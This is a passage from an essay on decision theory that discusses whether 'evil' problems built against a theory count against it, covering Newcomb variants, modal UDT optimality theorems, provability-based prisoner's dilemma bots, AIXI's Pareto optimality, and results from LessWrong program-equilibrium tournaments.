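A game with two envelopes shows a drawback of the new measure. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take Y, and is otherwise empty. An agent who takes X averages $10, when Y would have brought her $20, so she destroys $10. An agent who takes Y gets $20, when X would have brought her an average of $90, so she destroys $70. The measure therefore requires an agent to take X, although people who take X average half as much as people who take Y. Gallow's two-boxer accepts that circumstances can leave rational agents poor. The one-boxer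 remains unconvinced, because she thinks she should get credit for the millions for leaving the thousands behind. The measure is built on the assumption that she should not, so it can't settle the original dispute.

### Who faced the same choice

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of the 2017 case for FDT, Schwarz denies that FDT's followers plainly do better. He imagines a blackmailer, very good at predicting people, who threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless her victim pays $1. The victim will never be in such a position again. A follower of CDT pays, while a follower of FDT refuses and faces ruin. CDT does far better if we count only people who have received a demand, but FDT may do better if we also count those the blackmailer left alone because she expected them to refuse. A commenter on the review objected that a perfect predictor would never threaten a follower of FDT,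 so the loss is impossible. Schwarz replied that he meant a reliable predictor who is sometimes wrong.

Schwarz also doesn't think that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness settles which people to count. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair by this definition, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the closed box, which the agent does not control. If "depends" means "is evidentially linked to", then EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz thinks that FDT may do better in many fair games, but only if "depends" is read in a way tailored to FDT.

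He also gives an example in which a follower of FDT seems to fare worse. A man is sure that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have the child, and his life is much worse than that of a CDT follower who chose not to have one. Yudkowsky and Soares might exclude the case because the man's existence depended on what his father did. But a causal theorist excludes Newcomb's problem for a similar reason, that its outcome depends on what the predictor did.

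In his discussion of the taunt, Schwarz traces the disagreement to what counts as facing the same choice, which determines who wins. He favours comparing agents who are alike in every relevant fact outside their control. Ahmed compares agents who know the same things when they choose. Defenders of FDT seem to compare agents whose games fit the same general description, whatever they find in the boxes.

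| What must be the same for both agents | Richer group if one box is closed | Richer group if both are transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside their control | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Information when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| General description of the game | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz admits he can't justify his own method without assuming something his opponents deny, and he thinks they can't justify theirs either. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question when used to decide between theories.

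### When everyone meets the same boxes

In DP(XDT), every player faces the same boxes with the same contents, so the causal theorist cannot excuse a loss by her own standard for comparing agents. Skalse observes that Joyce's defence, that one-boxers and two-boxers have different options, therefore does not apply.

If the builder targets CDT, and CDT permits just one of the boxes, CDT's followers end up with $1,000 less than rivals who take the other, even though both had an equal opportunity in Wells's sense. CDT also does worse when we count the wealth that each choice creates, at least if we go by what the boxes really contain. Its follower destroys $1,000 by leaving the fuller box, and the rival creates $1,000 by taking it. The causal theorist can't simply blame the builder either, because both groups face the same builder and the same rule, and Wells said that an inability common to two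 groups can't explain why one is poorer.

Problem 1 is also a fair comparison under the requirement of equal opportunity, because Omega fills box B for everybody. A follower of TDT leaves behind $1,000 that was causally available to her. A causal theorist can count this loss against TDT while dismissing CDT's loss in Newcomb's problem, but she must then also count CDT's loss in DP(CDT).

She needs a complaint other than unequal menus to call both Newcomb's problem and DP(CDT) unfair. She might object that the builder designed DP(CDT) around CDT's verdict. But that objection seems to apply to Wells's game too, because he set up his light so that EDT would recommend paying for the box.

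The causal theorist might instead require that the agents have the same beliefs when they choose. This would rule out DP(CDT), where an agent who knows that she follows CDT can treat her choice as evidence of what CDT permits, and so of what is in the opaque box, while her rival can't. Skalse notes that it would also rule out Newcomb's problem when the players can predict their own choices, so the causal theorist would get both of the exclusions she wants. But Ahmed objects to Wells's fee on the same grounds, so if she adopts this requirement, she can no longer use Newcomb Coin Toss against EDT.

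## The view that the loser lacked information, not judgement

Suppose XDT recommends taking only the transparent box in DP(XDT). The opaque box then contains $2,000, so any player can choose between $1,000 and $2,000. If both amounts were visible, a follower of XDT would take the $2,000, as would a follower of any plausible theory. DP(XDT) is hard for XDT only because the rules specify the contents of the opaque box in terms of what XDT recommends.

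This suggests a lenient reading of such losses, in which the loser chose as well as she could given what she could know or work out, and the winner had something she lacked. Similarly, we don't call a person foolish for declining a lottery ticket that later wins.

As Skalse points out, the comparison with a lottery is imperfect. Someone who declines a ticket has no evidence about which number will come up, whereas a player in DP(XDT) knows the rule and, if she follows XDT, presumably knows XDT too. The rule and XDT together entail what is in the box, so she lacks only the result of a calculation. A defender of the lenient reading must count such results as information, but standard probability theory doesn't, because it requires a rational agent to be certain of every logical truth.

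### Three senses in which two agents face the same problem

A difference in winnings tells us about two theories only if their followers faced the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three things this could mean.

- Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and acts, each act has the same consequences, and corresponding outcomes have the same utility.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents make identical observations before they choose.
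- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

People who see the same things usually draw the same conclusions. In DP(XDT), however, followers of XDT and YDT see the same boxes and hear the same rule but are in different epistemic states.

Suppose each agent knows which theory she follows and is sure to act on it. If a follower of XDT takes the opaque box, XDT must permit taking it, so the box is empty. YDT reverses XDT's recommendation, so if a follower of YDT takes the opaque box, XDT must recommend the transparent one, and the opaque box is full. The two agents therefore expect different payoffs from the same act.

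| | If she takes the transparent box | If she takes the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of XDT expects | $1,000 | $0 |
| Follower of YDT expects | $1,000 | $2,000 |

If two problems are the same only when they are epistemically equivalent, the two agents faced different problems, and YDT's extra $1,000 doesn't show that it outperformed XDT in either of them.

This defence also rules out comparing agents in Newcomb's problem who can predict their own choices, since one expects a full box and the other an empty one. We could still compare agents who can't. Skalse says only that this restriction may seem undesirable, but it is awkward for one-boxers who defend their choice by pointing out that they end up with more money. It is also odd that two people could become comparable just by forgetting which theory they follow.

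Skalse considers another defence, in which both agents face the same problem and both choose correctly. XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. But it also seems hard to call the follower of YDT wrong for taking the $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to make this idea precise, and suspects that it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

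### An axiom that reveals the payoffs

If the loser lacks only information, she should stop losing when someone supplies it. Fallenstein proved a result of this kind for modal UDT, Vladimir Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory in the language of provability logic. A modal UDT agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, like the version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe. For each outcome, it goes through its possible acts and looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), optionally with an extra axiom φ, that if it does the act, it gets that outcome. It does the first act for which it finds such a proof. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it does the first act on its list.

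Fallenstein's theorem states that for every provably extensional modal game, there is a true axiom φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get in that game.

The axiom, φ, is a list of what the acts pay. In an extensional game each act leads to one outcome, whoever performs it, so some list such as "the left box pays $1,000 and the right box pays $2,000" is true, even if it is hard to discover. Since PA can prove that the game is extensional, PA and φ together prove that anyone who takes the right box gets $2,000. In particular, they prove that modal UDT gets $2,000 if it takes the right box. The search will find this proof unless it stops earlier.

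Modal UDT could stop earlier if it found a misleading proof. In logic, "if I take the left box, I get $2,000" counts as true whenever the agent does not take the left box, however little is in it. But if modal UDT found a proof of this statement, it would take the left box. PA and φ are true, so they prove only truths, and the agent would really get $2,000. The left box pays $1,000, so there is no such proof, and modal UDT takes the right box.

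Fallenstein's optimality theorem shows that once a game is fixed, there is an axiom that lets modal UDT win it. This is compatible with the theorem that every modal theory loses its own evil problem, because modal UDT with a new axiom is a new procedure and, like the strengthened proof-seeker, has an evil problem of its own.

Suppose the version with no extra axiom has the left box first on its list. In the game built against it, it finds no proof that either box brings $2,000. It can prove that the left box brings $1,000, because PA proves that this version gets $1,000 whatever it does. So it takes the left box, but the $2,000 is in the right one. If we add an axiom that states what each box pays, it takes the right box and gets the $2,000.

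The proof works for any true axioms that imply the list of payoffs. It is therefore a theorem that whenever modal UDT with true axioms misses the best outcome in a provably extensional game, it lacked information, because its axioms did not imply the list.

Modal UDT also cannot predict its own choice in a game it loses. If its axioms proved that it would not take the left box, they would trivially prove that if it takes the left box, it gets the best outcome. The search would then stop at the best outcome, and modal UDT would get it.

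A follower of XDT who understands DP(XDT) knows that the box she leaves behind contains $2,000, so the view that the loser lacked information fits her less well than it fits modal UDT.

### Consistency axioms instead of a list

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a more general kind of axiom can replace the list of payoffs, which is open to the objection that it is tailored to a single game. Barasz and colleagues describe a sequence of systems stronger than PA, in which PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n can prove the answer to any question about an act's payoff in a provably extensional modal game, if n is large enough, so modal UDT can use PA+n instead of the list.

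In the game built against modal UDT with no extra axiom, one can show that the right box holds the $2,000 if PA+1 is consistent. PA+2 has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, so it proves that the money is in the right box.

No single level in the sequence PA, PA+1 and so on is high enough for every game. In *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*, Fallenstein suggested a version of modal UDT that starts with PA, moves to PA+1 if it cannot tell what some act leads to, and continues up to a fixed level. Such an agent would handle many games without being given the level each one requires in advance.

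### Matching a rival whose result the agent can prove

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger form of the optimality theorem. Suppose a rival theory plays a provably extensional game, and modal UDT's true axioms prove which act the rival chooses and which outcome it gets. Then modal UDT does at least as well in that game.

Suppose the axioms prove that the rival takes the right box and gets $2,000. Since the game is provably extensional, they also prove that modal UDT would get $2,000 by taking the right box. Modal UDT's search stops there, or earlier at an outcome at least as good, so it doesn't need a proof of what the left box pays.

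The theorem fits a weaker standard of optimality that Christiano had proposed. Given a competitor's decisions, a theory should be able to do at least as well as that competitor, but we should not expect it to match every competitor without that information. Christiano thought some weakening was unavoidable, because even a good theory with ten years to compute can't be expected to match a competitor that has eleven.

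Benya_Fallenstein put a harder case to him, which drnickbone had described in the original post on evil problems. The builder offers three or more boxes and works out how likely the victim is to choose each one. She puts the prize in the box with the lowest probability, or in the first such box if several tie. If the victim's probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the prize is in the third box. With N boxes, the lowest probability, and so the victim's chance of winning, is at most 1/N. A rival who works out which box holds the prize wins it every time.

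Christiano replied that the set-up "plays a computational trick". To find the prize, a follower of CDT has to work out what a follower of UDT would do, so she has to think for strictly longer, and it is no surprise that she does better. In his view she wins "just by knowing something the UDT agent doesn't", and a follower of UDT who was told her decision could do equally well. He added that this family of problems seems to rely on ignoring the limits on how much agents can compute.

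His explanation covers rivals who find the prize by reasoning, but not someone who always takes the third box out of habit and may also win every time. This hardly weakens the lenient reading, though, because we have no more reason to admire her judgement than that of someone who buys a winning lottery ticket.

Christiano also asked whether the counterexample needs a prize that can jump to another box when the victim's probabilities change slightly. A follow-up comment described a version of Newcomb's problem without such jumps. In that version, someone tells a UDT agent that a CDT agent will take both boxes. Let x be the probability that the UDT agent then takes only the closed box. The closed box contains $1,000,000 with probability x, whichever agent is playing.

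- The UDT agent expects x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000.
- The CDT agent expects x × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The UDT agent does best if x is 1, but then finishes $1,000 behind the CDT agent, as in Problem 1. She already knows what the CDT agent does, but copying that choice would reduce her payoff to $1,000 because the closed box would be empty. So knowing what a rival decides isn't always enough to do as well as the rival.

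The theorem about modal UDT is correct but does not apply to this game, because it requires that the agent can prove what the rival will win as well as what the rival will do. Here nobody could truthfully tell the agent the rival's winnings in advance. If modal UDT learned that the rival would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, it would take both boxes too. The simulated agent would do the same on hearing the same message, so the closed box would be empty and the message would be false.

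### Opponents that exceed an agent's foresight

In the games so far, the builder designed the rules to defeat one particular agent. WaitFairBot, a numbered family of programs in the work of Barasz and colleagues, shows that an agent can lose for lack of information even when nobody designed the game to defeat it. Version K plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with Version K.

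If these systems are all consistent, the first condition never prevents WaitFairBot from cooperating. It only affects what other programs can prove about WaitFairBot. To prove that version K cooperates, an opponent has to prove that PA+K is consistent, and Gödel's theorem implies that PA+K cannot prove this.

FairBot looks for proofs in PA, finds no proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and defects. PA+K then contains no proof that FairBot cooperates, so WaitFairBot defects too, and each gets 1. Either program would have cooperated if it had found a proof that the other would, and each would then have got 2.

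Barasz and colleagues sketch an argument that the same happens to every modal agent that defects against DefectBot. An opponent that reasons with axioms below a level set by K cannot distinguish WaitFairBot from DefectBot. A modal agent checks only finitely many statements about its opponent, so its decision to defect against DefectBot is settled at some finite level. If K is higher than that level, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot. WaitFairBot then finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects as well.

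Stronger axioms help against any particular version. If FairBot looks for proofs in PA+(K+1) instead of PA, it and version K cooperate, but it then fails against version K+1. As with the optimality theorem, some amount of information is enough to do well in each game in the series, but no fixed amount is enough for the whole series.

CooperateBot, meanwhile, gets 2 from every version, because it cooperates with everyone and PA can prove that it does. It does better than FairBot in that match, but it can't predict anything about its opponent, so we can infer little about its judgement from its success.

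Barasz and colleagues give another example in which stronger axioms would not help. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit this, since JustBot will cooperate with it while it defects and scores 3. A modal agent can't do the same because JustBot provably behaves like FairBot, so the agent has to treat the two alike and scores at most 2 against JustBot.

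### Whether enough information means the answer

A sceptic may find the optimality theorem less impressive because its extra axiom gives the agent the payoff of each box. An agent that knows the left box pays $1,000 and the right box pays $2,000 has only to pick the larger number. The victim of a targeted game failed at the earlier step of finding out which box was better.

A standard that supplies the list still rules out some procedures. An agent who always takes the alphabetically first option would take the left box even if she had the list, so her loss, unlike that of modal UDT without the axiom, shows bad judgement. A carelessly designed proof-searcher might also fail by acting on one of the misleading proofs described above. Fallenstein had to show that modal UDT never does this in an extensional game with a true list.

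The standard is not neutral between the major theories either. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who runs the agent's own procedure is an extensional game, and its list assigns $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking both. A follower of causal decision theory could accept this list and still take both boxes. By this standard, she chose badly with full information. She would answer that the list correctly records what one-boxers and two-boxers receive, but not what she would gain by switching from one act to the other. So the standard has content, but part of it is a view about Newcomb's problem that causal decision theorists reject.

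Replacing the list with consistency axioms makes the theorem look less like it hands the victim the answer, since these axioms aren't about boxes or payoffs. But anyone who relies on proofs in PA presumably believes that PA is consistent, and then has good reason to accept the consistency of PA+1, and so on upwards. If the victim loses because it doesn't use a statement that its designer already believes, we could reasonably call this a shortcoming of the design. The next level up would always have defeated the victim anyway, but that doesn't explain why the design stopped at this level and not a higher one.

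Fallenstein also described a game that fits the lenient reading badly. In a version with dollar payoffs, the right box always pays $1,000. The left box pays $2,000, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that always takes the left box gets $2,000, while modal UDT without extra axioms takes the right box and gets $1,000.

Modal UDT takes the right box because it can prove that if it takes the left box, it gets nothing. This statement is true, but only because modal UDT doesn't take the left box. It can also prove that the right box brings it $1,000, so it has a proved answer for each box and no sign that it lacks information. Its mistake is to treat a true "if" statement as a guide to what would happen if it chose differently, which looks like a fault of judgement. The optimality theorem doesn't rule this out because the payoff depends on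 what PA can prove about the agent, not only on what the agent does.

Modal UDT takes the left box in this game if we add the consistency of PA to its axioms, so a defender could say that it lacked information. But one can define an analogous game for a version with stronger axioms. In each such game, the agent again has a proof about every option and no sign that one of those proofs is misleading.

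Barasz and colleagues leave open whether modal agents have a natural definition of optimality that some agent can meet and that is still demanding enough to be interesting. Comparing only procedures with equal information would not be enough to provide one. Even if two procedures have the same true axioms and unlimited time to search for proofs, a builder can still write an extensional game against either of them. In that game, an agent who takes the winning box out of habit will beat the targeted procedure without using any axioms.

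## The view that procedures should be judged on the games they are likely to meet

Wei Dai suggested looking for the decision theory with the best trade-offs over the problems that people, or the AI systems they build, can expect to face. The three previous views all try to separate losses that count against a procedure from those that do not, but he sees no need to. He made the suggestion in a discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-compute the predictor. He asked why anyone would define a class of fair games that excludes this problem. He thought such a class might help in stating a theory's technical properties, but otherwise it looked to him like a way to justify not solving certain problems.

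On this view, a procedure's score is the sum of its payoffs in all games, each weighted by the probability of meeting that game. Suppose an agent expects to meet only two kinds of game: Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and Problem 1, where Omega has simulated a follower of TDT. TDT's followers average $979,000 more than CDT's in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in Problem 1. TDT therefore scores higher unless Problem 1 is at least 979 times as likely as Newcomb's problem.

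The stakes matter as much as the frequencies. If box A in Problem 1 held $900,000, TDT's followers would still leave it, and TDT would have the lower score once Problem 1 was about 1.09 times as likely as Newcomb's problem.

Wei Dai also doubted that doing well in Agent Simulates Predictor must make an agent do much worse elsewhere. If one theory does well in problems of that kind and badly in the rest, and another does the reverse, a third procedure could work out which kind of problem it faces and follow the theory that suits it. One difficulty is that the weak predictor would have to foresee the choice of this longer, combined procedure. The combined procedure also has an evil problem of its own. Another participant defended fair classes as a research tool, since one had led to CDT and another to TDT, and saw coping with unfair games as a separate, practical job.

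### Why TrollBot should be rare

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by appealing to the opponents it is likely to meet. It does well against opponents that act without regard to what anyone else will do, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and against those that respond to predictions in an intelligible way, such as FairBot. TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot, defeats it, but they say that nobody should expect to encounter a TrollBot "arising naturally". They had not found an elegant way to formalize this reasoning.

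They use the same kind of reasoning to explain why FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a fault. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and she feels no duty to cooperate in return by spreading it. Many things in the world can fill CooperateBot's role, so a procedure that handles CooperateBot badly will often get worse results.

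One argument that TrollBot is rare is that it harms itself. We can model this with a large population of programs that meet at random, play the prisoner's dilemma, and leave copies in proportion to their winnings. The programs' definitions determine what each program in the left-hand column gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
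| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| TrollBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TrollBot cooperates only with CooperateBot. It defects against everyone else, including copies of itself, and they defect in return. PrudentBot never gets less than TrollBot from the same opponent, and it gets a point more from CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. If the population contains any PrudentBots at the start, they multiply faster than the TrollBots, whose share shrinks towards zero. The only case in which another program does better than PrudentBot is against TrollBot (the last column), and that column matters less as TrollBots disappear.

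TrollBot dies out because it punishes PrudentBot and so misses a point that FairBot would have earned in its place. The argument doesn't apply to an opponent who loses nothing by punishing, or who gains from it. In a game where one player wins what the other loses, anyone who has worked out a rival's procedure gains by exploiting it. People also punish some ways of bargaining because they find them unfair, and where they draw the line may seem arbitrary to an outsider. How often an agent meets such opponents has to be found by observation, and it may change once a procedure becomes popular enough to be worth exploiting.

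### Why some weighting is unavoidable

We can't avoid the question of likelihood by finding a procedure that does well everywhere. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no such procedure exists, even for the simple task of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of learning from experience. Putnam held that such a method should eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry it out.

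*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no method meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor that looks at the digits so far and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. The builder computes these probabilities, writes down a digit to which the predictor gave at most 50%, and repeats this forever. A computer can generate the sequence because it can run the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 50%.

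A simple sequence can defeat Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from frequencies. The rule puts the probability that the next digit is a 1 at (ones so far + 1) ÷ (digits so far + 2).

1. Before the first digit, the rule gives each digit 1/2. The builder writes 0 whenever there is a tie, so she writes 0.
2. The rule now gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so she writes 1.
3. The counts are level again, which makes another tie, and she writes 0.

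The sequence continues 010101... A rival who expects the digits to alternate is right every time after the first, while Laplace's rule does worse than a coin flip on half the digits and no better than one on the rest. The builder used the same method as in DP(XDT).

A predictor can learn every computable pattern by taking a weighted average of all computable predictors and shifting weight towards those that have done well. Its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most a fixed amount. But no computer can calculate this average, so, as Sterkenburg observes, allowing only predictors that a computer can run excludes this one.

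Even when no one has designed a game to defeat it, a procedure that does better than average in some games must do worse than average in others if all games count equally. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose two predictors, Repeat and Switch, see the first digit of a three-digit sequence and then predict the second and third in turn. Repeat always expects the next digit to match the previous one, and Switch expects it to differ. Each gets a point for every correct prediction.

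| Sequence | Repeat's points | Switch's points | Weight if all sequences are equally likely | Weight if each digit matches the last 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 001 or 110 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 011 or 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 010 or 101 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, every predictor averages 1 point, including Repeat and Switch, because whatever the digits so far, half of the sequences that begin with them continue with 0 and half with 1. With the weights in the last column, Repeat averages 1.6 points and Switch averages 0.4.

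Equal weights are not neutral, though, because they imply that the past carries no information about the future, which hardly anyone believes. Sterkenburg also points out that a precise no-free-lunch theorem has to specify the learning problem and what counts as success, and that a free lunch is possible if the notion of success is weak enough. More generally, every learning method relies on assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

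Despite these results, we might still hope to discard a procedure if some rival did as well in every game and better in one. A procedure with no such rival is called Pareto optimal. Marcus Hutter proved that this is true of AIXI, his idealised agent that gives some weight to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that every other agent is Pareto optimal too, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from them.

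In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that produces the observations and rewards from what the agent has done so far. A policy specifies an action for each possible history. Rewards in the distant future count for less, so that the total is finite.

1. Suppose that policy B does at least as well as policy A in every computable environment, and better in one.
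2. Then there is some history after which A and B choose different actions.
3. The builder writes an environment that reproduces this history. It then pays a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action, and 0 forever if she takes any other.
4. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the first step.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each one protects a policy from a rival. The builder needs to know only one history and one action, and doesn't have to be able to compute A. She can write the environment as a machine with finite memory, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose at random.

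A buddy environment rewards actions alone, and its rule need not mention any policy. It is less contrived than an evil problem, because real jobs and habitats also reward one action and punish another. By Leike and Hutter's result, for any given rival there is an environment where an agent who does nothing does better, provided the rival acts differently while rewards still count. So we can't rule out even this agent without deciding that some environments matter more than others.

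*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses driving as an example. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving, because a system that starts with knowledge of roads would drive better. That system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but this wouldn't matter to its passengers.

### Whoever chooses the weights chooses the winner

The obvious objection is that we can make almost any procedure win by choosing how to weight the games. Leike and Hutter prove this for a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. An environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the weights do too.

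Leike and Hutter rig the measure against AIXI by putting most of the weight on one environment, which never gives any reward after AIXI's first action but gives the maximum reward forever after any other. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They can also rig the measure in favour of any computable policy, even doing nothing, so that its intelligence score comes as close as they like to the maximum.

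An agent's own weights can mislead her just as badly. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", which gives high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to some policy, but gives her no further reward once she departs from it. Suppose she gives this world 99% and ordinary possibilities 1%. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so she sticks to it as long as she expects it to bring more than that. While she does, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so she never sees evidence against it and her probability stays at 99%.

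A defender of weighting can reply that these weights are absurd. On this view, we should weight games by how likely they are, and nobody has any reason to put 99.9% on a world that punishes AIXI's first move. People can disagree about how likely a game is, but they can also look for evidence, as an insurer does before setting a premium. If two theorists disagree about which decision theory is better only because they expect different games, they disagree about a matter of fact and can investigate it.

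Judging procedures by the games they are likely to meet works better for ordinary games than for unusual ones. We can count how often shops haggle or how often people keep promises to strangers who read them well, but we have no statistics on how often anyone meets a predictor like Omega. When a game is rare and its stakes are very large, a small difference between two guesses about its probability can reverse the ranking of two decision theories.

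It would help to have a natural set of weights that needed no evidence. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter's results show that agents who act have no such guarantee. One attempt to find a natural choice of language weighted each candidate by how easily the others could simulate it, but no stable set of such weights exists. Another idea is to accept only languages that translate easily to and from a standard one, but then the standard language has to be chosen. This test also doesn't reliably exclude dogma, because a language that makes the agent about 99% sure of the punishing world needs only about seven extra bits to run programs from the standard one.

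Experience can correct an agent's initial weights only if the agent tries things out, as the dogmatic prior shows. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with added exploration, whose average result approaches the best available whatever language sets the initial weights. They are not sure that approaching the best available result is a good standard. BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because it is then doing as well as it still can.

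I think the best reply is that the other views use weights too. Excluding a game from the fair class gives it a weight of zero, and counting every game in the class gives each of them some weight above zero. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* cancelled each unfair game against its mirror image by giving both the same weight. Sterkenburg describes a common view among Bayesians that a learner's starting probabilities express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. If everyone who learns from experience relies on such assumptions, they are not a special defect of this way of comparing decision theories. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that giving one source of data more weight improves a predictor's predictions for that source but probably worsens them for some other source.

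A harder problem is that how likely someone is to meet a game can depend on the procedure they follow. For instance, a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay will rarely threaten followers of FDT, because they refuse. Paying looks sensible if we take the threat as given, but not if we count how a policy of refusing affects the chance of being threatened. Decision theorists have long disagreed about what to hold fixed in such cases, so weighting games by likelihood can settle how much a game matters but not which theory does better in it.

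### Opponents that people have actually written

Tournaments between programs give some evidence about which opponents occur. In 2013, members of LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program could read its opponent's source code. Every entry played one round against every other, with ten seconds to answer. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

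*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two had 38 and 36. All three top programs ignored the opponent's code and acted randomly, and Sy's was biased towards defecting. Luck strongly affected this ranking. Three entries that always cooperated, and so should have done equally well, got 24, 26 and 28 points. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, these three averaged about 26 each. Sy's program fell to third with 35, behind an entry by Quinn with 37 and one by selbram with 36.

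Entrants sent their code privately to the organiser, so unsurprisingly none of them seems to have written a program against one particular rival. But several tried to exploit or punish a type of program.

- Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else after a pause of nine seconds. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get nothing. Quinn's program still got 1 point, as it would have from mutual defection, so the punishment was free.
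- BloodyShrimp's program defected if its opponent's code changed length during simulation. This was a trap for a design that another entrant had described in a public tutorial. The opponents it managed to exploit were mostly simpler programs of a different kind, resembling the example in the contest rules.
- The lowest-scoring entry looked for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread" in its opponent's code. It came last in the repeated tournament as well.

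Before the deadline, one participant also announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a rule close to TrollBot's. According to a later comment, the program he submitted did the opposite and defected against anyone who fell for the announcement. So programs that respond to how an opponent plays in another match, or at least threats to enter them, did appear, but the aim was to gain points from rivals rather than to enforce a strange preference.

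Quinn's result fits poorly with the argument that punishers die out. Stalling took points from others without raising or lowering Quinn's own score, so it can't explain why that score was high, and selbram's entry came second although it never cooperated in the original run. Still, where only rank matters, reducing a rival's points is as good as gaining some, and selection works against punishers only when punishing lowers their own score.

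The tournament also shows how easily people misjudge which opponents they will meet. One commenter thought the more ambitious entrants had prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. BloodyShrimp partly agreed, adding that some entries failed to exploit simple programs because they were trying to trick complicated ones. Several people expected random programs to do badly in any second tournament, since everyone would now test for them. Players learn, so the games that are likely at one time can be a poor guide to those that are likely later.

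In 2014, another member ran a tournament in which programs played 100 rounds against each opponent and could simulate their opponents but not read their code. *Followup to: Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* reports the results for eleven programs over 1,000 repetitions of the tournament. Each repetition eliminated the lower-scoring programs in stages. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. Both simulated each opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would and defected if it would not. In 963 of the repetitions they shared the win with a third program of the same type. Pip, which used almost 500 lines of code to classify its opponents, never survived the first stage.

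One entry, SimHatingTitForTat, was designed to punish programs that used simulation to exploit it. It could not detect simulation, so it defected against any opponent that had ever departed from tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It survived the first stage every time but never won. Because it punished opponents for their moves, a simulating program could avoid punishment by sticking to tit-for-tat. In matches that a participant examined, DavidMonRoBot did this until the last turn, when it defected.

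These were small contests among readers of one website, many of whom were writing in an unfamiliar programming language, so they are weak evidence about markets or diplomacy. Still, they suggest that targeting depends on what a builder knows and what she could gain. The clearest attempt in 2013 to exploit a particular design came after that design was published.

### An exploit that works on other programs

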